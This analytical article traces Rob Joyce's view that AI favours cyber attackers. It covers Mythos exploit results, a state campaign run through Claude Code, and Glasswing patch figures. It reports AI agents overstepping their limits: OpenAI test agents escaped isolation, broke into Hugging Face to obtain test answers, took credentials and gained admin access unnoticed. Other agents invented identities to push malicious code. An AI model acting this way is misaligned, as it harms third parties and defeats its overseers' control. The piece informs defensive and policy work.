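In January 2024 Joyce called AI a near-term advantage for defenders, but he changed his mind after he retired, and by 2026 he was warning that attackers would exploit software flaws faster than anyone could fix them. His reason was the time it takes to fix a flaw, not that attackers had better AI. Both sides can use AI to find a flaw, but an attacker can use it at once, while defenders have to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. The evidence so far supports him on old and neglected systems, but his case is weaker for organizations that patch quickly and limit what an intruder can reach.

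### How his view changed

In August 2024 Joyce was still talking mainly about speed. He said that generative AI "increases the pace and speed" of attacks (Mitchell, 2024, *Former NSA cyber leader Joyce says automation is key*).

He went further at the RSA Conference in April 2025, predicting that AI would be good at finding bugs that year and would develop exploits soon after. Developing exploits is a separate skill, and an attacker needs it to get in. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, Joyce (2026) recalled telling audiences, reporters and company boards at the time that AI would "rewrite the offense-defense balance". The term refers to whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more.

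Joyce doubted that defenders would use the same tools to fix their software first, as many people hoped. He told a Google security conference in September 2025 that "we suck at patching." Cybersecurity Dive reported that he expected big technology companies to cope, but not the owners of old, unsupported systems. He compared what might follow to a West Coast firestorm that burns things to the ground before people rebuild them stronger.

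Joyce had once expected language models to help hackers mainly with phishing and with fake images, audio and video, not with the technical stages of an attack. By August 2026 he was saying, "And boy, was I wrong," according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026).

### The patching argument

Joyce's argument starts with the patience of machines, which can go over code without tiring until they find a flaw, according to *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), Joyce Cyber's summary of his March 2026 talk. He said much the same about human hackers in 2016, but their persistence is limited by the need for sleep and by what their employers can afford to pay.

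Joyce's example in September 2025 was XBOW, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities. In June 2025 it reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, a service through which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Joyce emphasized its persistence, saying, "It jiggles every doorknob, everywhere, constantly." XBOW's ranking is better evidence of that persistence than of unusual skill, because rankings depend partly on how many valid reports a participant files.

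Exploits now follow the discovery of a flaw much faster. Many attacks hit customers who have not yet installed an available patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls this delay the "patch gap" and points out that the patch guides attackers to the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what the maker changed.

Anthropic tested how quickly its Mythos model could do this with flaws disclosed after its training data ended. The model produced its first exploit for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). It could crash the system with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. The exploits matter more than the crashes because controlling a system is much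 more useful to a spy or a thief than crashing it.

Patching has not sped up to match. In an example with invented numbers, a company takes 45 days to install a patch after its release, and attackers take 30 days to build an exploit, which leaves them 15 days to use it. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, they have 44 days, almost three times as long. To get back to 15 days, the company would have to install the patch within 16 days of its release.

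Some systems never get a patch. Joyce's April 2026 post lists business applications that nobody has touched in a decade, vendors' code that customers cannot change, industrial equipment, and devices whose makers have stopped updating them. He expects capable attackers to scan these first. These systems stay at risk until their owners replace them or disconnect them from the network.

The example measures only the opportunity for attack, which may not lead to damage. An attacker may never try that company, and one who does may get no further than the first machine. Joyce's argument therefore depends on how well organizations defend themselves in ways other than patching.

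### The Chinese campaign that used Claude

Joyce built his March 2026 talk around a real operation that he judged to have worked. In November 2025 Anthropic attributed a campaign against roughly thirty targets worldwide to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Just Security recounted that the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate 80 to 90% of the work. The group split the attack into steps and built a system of agents to carry them out, from mapping networks and finding flaws to taking the data.

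That was generous, because Anthropic's own report described only a small number of successful intrusions and noted that Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work. Some outside researchers objected that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces they needed to check its account or look for the same intruders elsewhere. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the labor the AI did, and it does not show that the group broke into more networks than it would have with human staff.

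The campaign is still good evidence that a state would trust AI with most of an operation, even at the risk of exposure. The Russian and criminal cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 make the campaign look less like an exception.

### How good is Mythos?

Joyce's sharpest warning came in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company held the model back from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. With Mythos, Anthropic engineers who had no security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning.

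Joyce's posts that month gave two success rates. On 8 April he wrote that Mythos produced a working proof of concept at its first attempt in over 80% of cases. Five days later, the Joyce Cyber summary of an industry briefing gave 72% for working exploits. A proof of concept only has to show that a flaw is real, for example by crashing the program, so its higher rate is not surprising, but Joyce did not name the test behind the 80% figure.

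The 72% appears to come from a test on the Firefox browser. Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits* ties the figure to browser exploits. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), Anthropic tested the models on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Mythos built 181 working exploits and partly succeeded another 29 times, while Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice. If Mythos made 250 attempts, 181 successes would be a rate of 72.4%.

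That is a huge improvement, but the models in this test started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, all in one program. Joyce also wrote that, given enough computing power, Mythos "finds a path to exploit essentially everything it is pointed at". Anthropic's broader test does not support that. Across about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took full control of only ten fully patched targets, though no earlier model had managed even one. More computing power might raise that number, but nobody has shown that Mythos would then succeed against all of them.

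Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried Mythos on a simulated company network. In three of ten attempts, Mythos completed all 32 steps of an attack and took over the whole network, the first model to do so, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result is strong evidence about the neglected networks Joyce worries about but little evidence about well-guarded ones.

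### What Project Glasswing fixed

Joyce welcomed Glasswing but thought it would harden only "a handful of platforms" from companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google. The project grew beyond that. Its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The project also covered open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

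Finding flaws turned out to be easier than getting them fixed. By May 2026 Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those. Anthropic reported that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May the company had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures that Openwall (2026) quoted from its public dashboard.

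Progress was still slow five months into the project, when VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of the findings. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people still had to check each one and coordinate the repair. These figures support Joyce's view of patching, but they also show a delay at an earlier stage. He talked mostly about customers who fail to install patches, whereas most of these flaws had no patch.

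Attackers have no such backlog, because they need only one flaw that works. They do not have to check the other 23,000 or avoid breaking anyone's software. But a flaw that only Anthropic knows about does no harm, so these flaws become dangerous only as others gain the ability to find them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic would not release details. If he is right, Joyce overrated Mythos, but he also overestimated how much time withholding it bought defenders, because others already had the same capability.

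### AI agents as insiders

Joyce also worried about the AI that companies install themselves. In August 2025 he contributed to a PwC publication on AI agents, writing the part about insider threats, a term that normally means employees who misuse their access. Companies often give agents broad permissions and access to sensitive systems. Joyce was concerned that an agent given bad instructions, set up incorrectly or controlled by a hacker could do damage at machine speed, without the hesitation that might stop a person.

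The following month he described hackers who had broken into a company and used its own AI agents to search for the files most useful for extortion. He expected North Korea, whose hackers steal money for the state, to become very good at attacking AI systems.

This warning is in tension with the April 2026 briefing's advice that companies should require the use of AI agents. The two are compatible only if companies tightly restrict what the agents can do, and a rushed company may skip those restrictions.

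### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had told them to attack it. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the agents' usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. They found a way onto it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and tried to get them. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents had gone "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

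Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also read some operational records and obtained credentials for internal systems. Hugging Face's staff and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security monitoring first raised an alert about the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

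On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Joyce called this "the most consequential hack" and said he had to go back to the Morris Worm for an equivalent, a program that spread by itself across the early internet in 1988 and disrupted thousands of computers. Joyce has ties to OpenAI. The Aspen Security Forum's *Rob Joyce* lists the company's Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw its review of the breach, among his current work.

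The comparison fails on damage, because WannaCry spread to about 150 countries, while the agents at Hugging Face took mostly test material. But Joyce was talking about how the breach would change people's thinking about their infrastructure, and he has a better case on that point. The Morris Worm led government and industry to change how they handled such incidents, and the July breach showed that AI agents could carry out a long intrusion against a real company that was defending itself, a condition Mythos had not faced in the British test.

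It also bore out his warning about insiders, because the agents were OpenAI's own and ran on its computers with its permission. In early August the AI Security Institute reported similar trouble with agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models, which took unauthorized actions on the public internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

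### The case for ordinary security

Many specialists reacted more calmly. Most of the experts interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) rejected the idea that AI agents had made existing defenses obsolete. The agents had stolen credentials and moved between connected systems, as human hackers do, only faster and without pause. The SANS Institute's account of an expert panel on the breach makes the same point in its title, *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*.

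In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, said companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and look for abnormal behavior. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dismissed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would work or survive.

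These criticisms apply only partly to Joyce, who has not based his argument on AI taking over the internet. He agrees that the tools mostly exploit years of neglect and do not invent new techniques. In *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, Starks (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, also holds that AI has exposed long-standing problems. Joyce and his critics disagree mainly about whether organizations will follow the security advice that everyone gives. Joyce spent years breaking into networks whose owners had not followed it, and he doubts that organizations will do so in time.

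Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, agrees with Joyce on that point. Axios reported in April 2026 that Mandia predicted "a near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged". He now runs another security company, so he too benefits from alarm about AI-enabled attacks. In June, an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models able to overwhelm government and business defenses were months away, according to *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026).

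### His forecast so far

Joyce estimated in an April post that adversaries would match Mythos in six to eighteen months, "certainly not longer", which means between October 2026 and October 2027. In July, experts interviewed for Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) thought open-source models were only months from being able to repeat the Hugging Face breach. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI wrote in August that open-source models would "soon" reach comparable capabilities.

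On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

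The rise came about when Joyce expected, and the FBI's warning concerns sectors that rely heavily on the old industrial equipment he had singled out. But neither agency's finding shows that adversaries have a model as good as Mythos, and attackers would not need one to run cheap, persistent attacks with known methods. The evidence so far largely supports Joyce's account of how AI helps attackers, while his forecast about their models has until October 2027 to come true.

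### What he tells defenders to do

Most of Joyce's advice is ordinary security work done faster. He tells organizations to list what they own, retire what they cannot defend and modernize what they have to keep. The April briefing adds logins that resist phishing and limits on what data can leave the network. Joyce also wants companies to test their own systems with AI agents before attackers do. In his March talk he argued that every company will be tested this way whether or not it pays for it, and that the only difference is who sees the results.

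Joyce's most controversial proposal is that companies should now "blindly accept patches" for devices connected directly to the internet and install them immediately. Companies normally test a patch before installing it widely, because a bad update can stop their business, as a CrowdStrike update did to many companies in 2024. Joyce would rather risk causing an outage than risk ransomware.

In the illustrative example, that would cut the attackers' 44 days to almost nothing. It also means trusting the manufacturer completely, so a hacker who corrupted an update at its source would reach every customer at once. That risk makes sense for an office firewall that a company can quickly restore, but less so for equipment that controls a water plant. Devices that no longer get patches wouldn't benefit.

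Joyce expects the attackers' advantage to be temporary. In March 2026 he said that Google's Big Sleep, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code Security were finding real flaws in major software, and that he expected software to be safer in the long run. Developers can use such tools to fix flaws before any customer installs the software. The April briefing compares the task to Y2K, when programmers around the world repaired software that might have failed on 1 January 2000. They had a fixed deadline, though, and no one was trying to exploit the faults before they finished.
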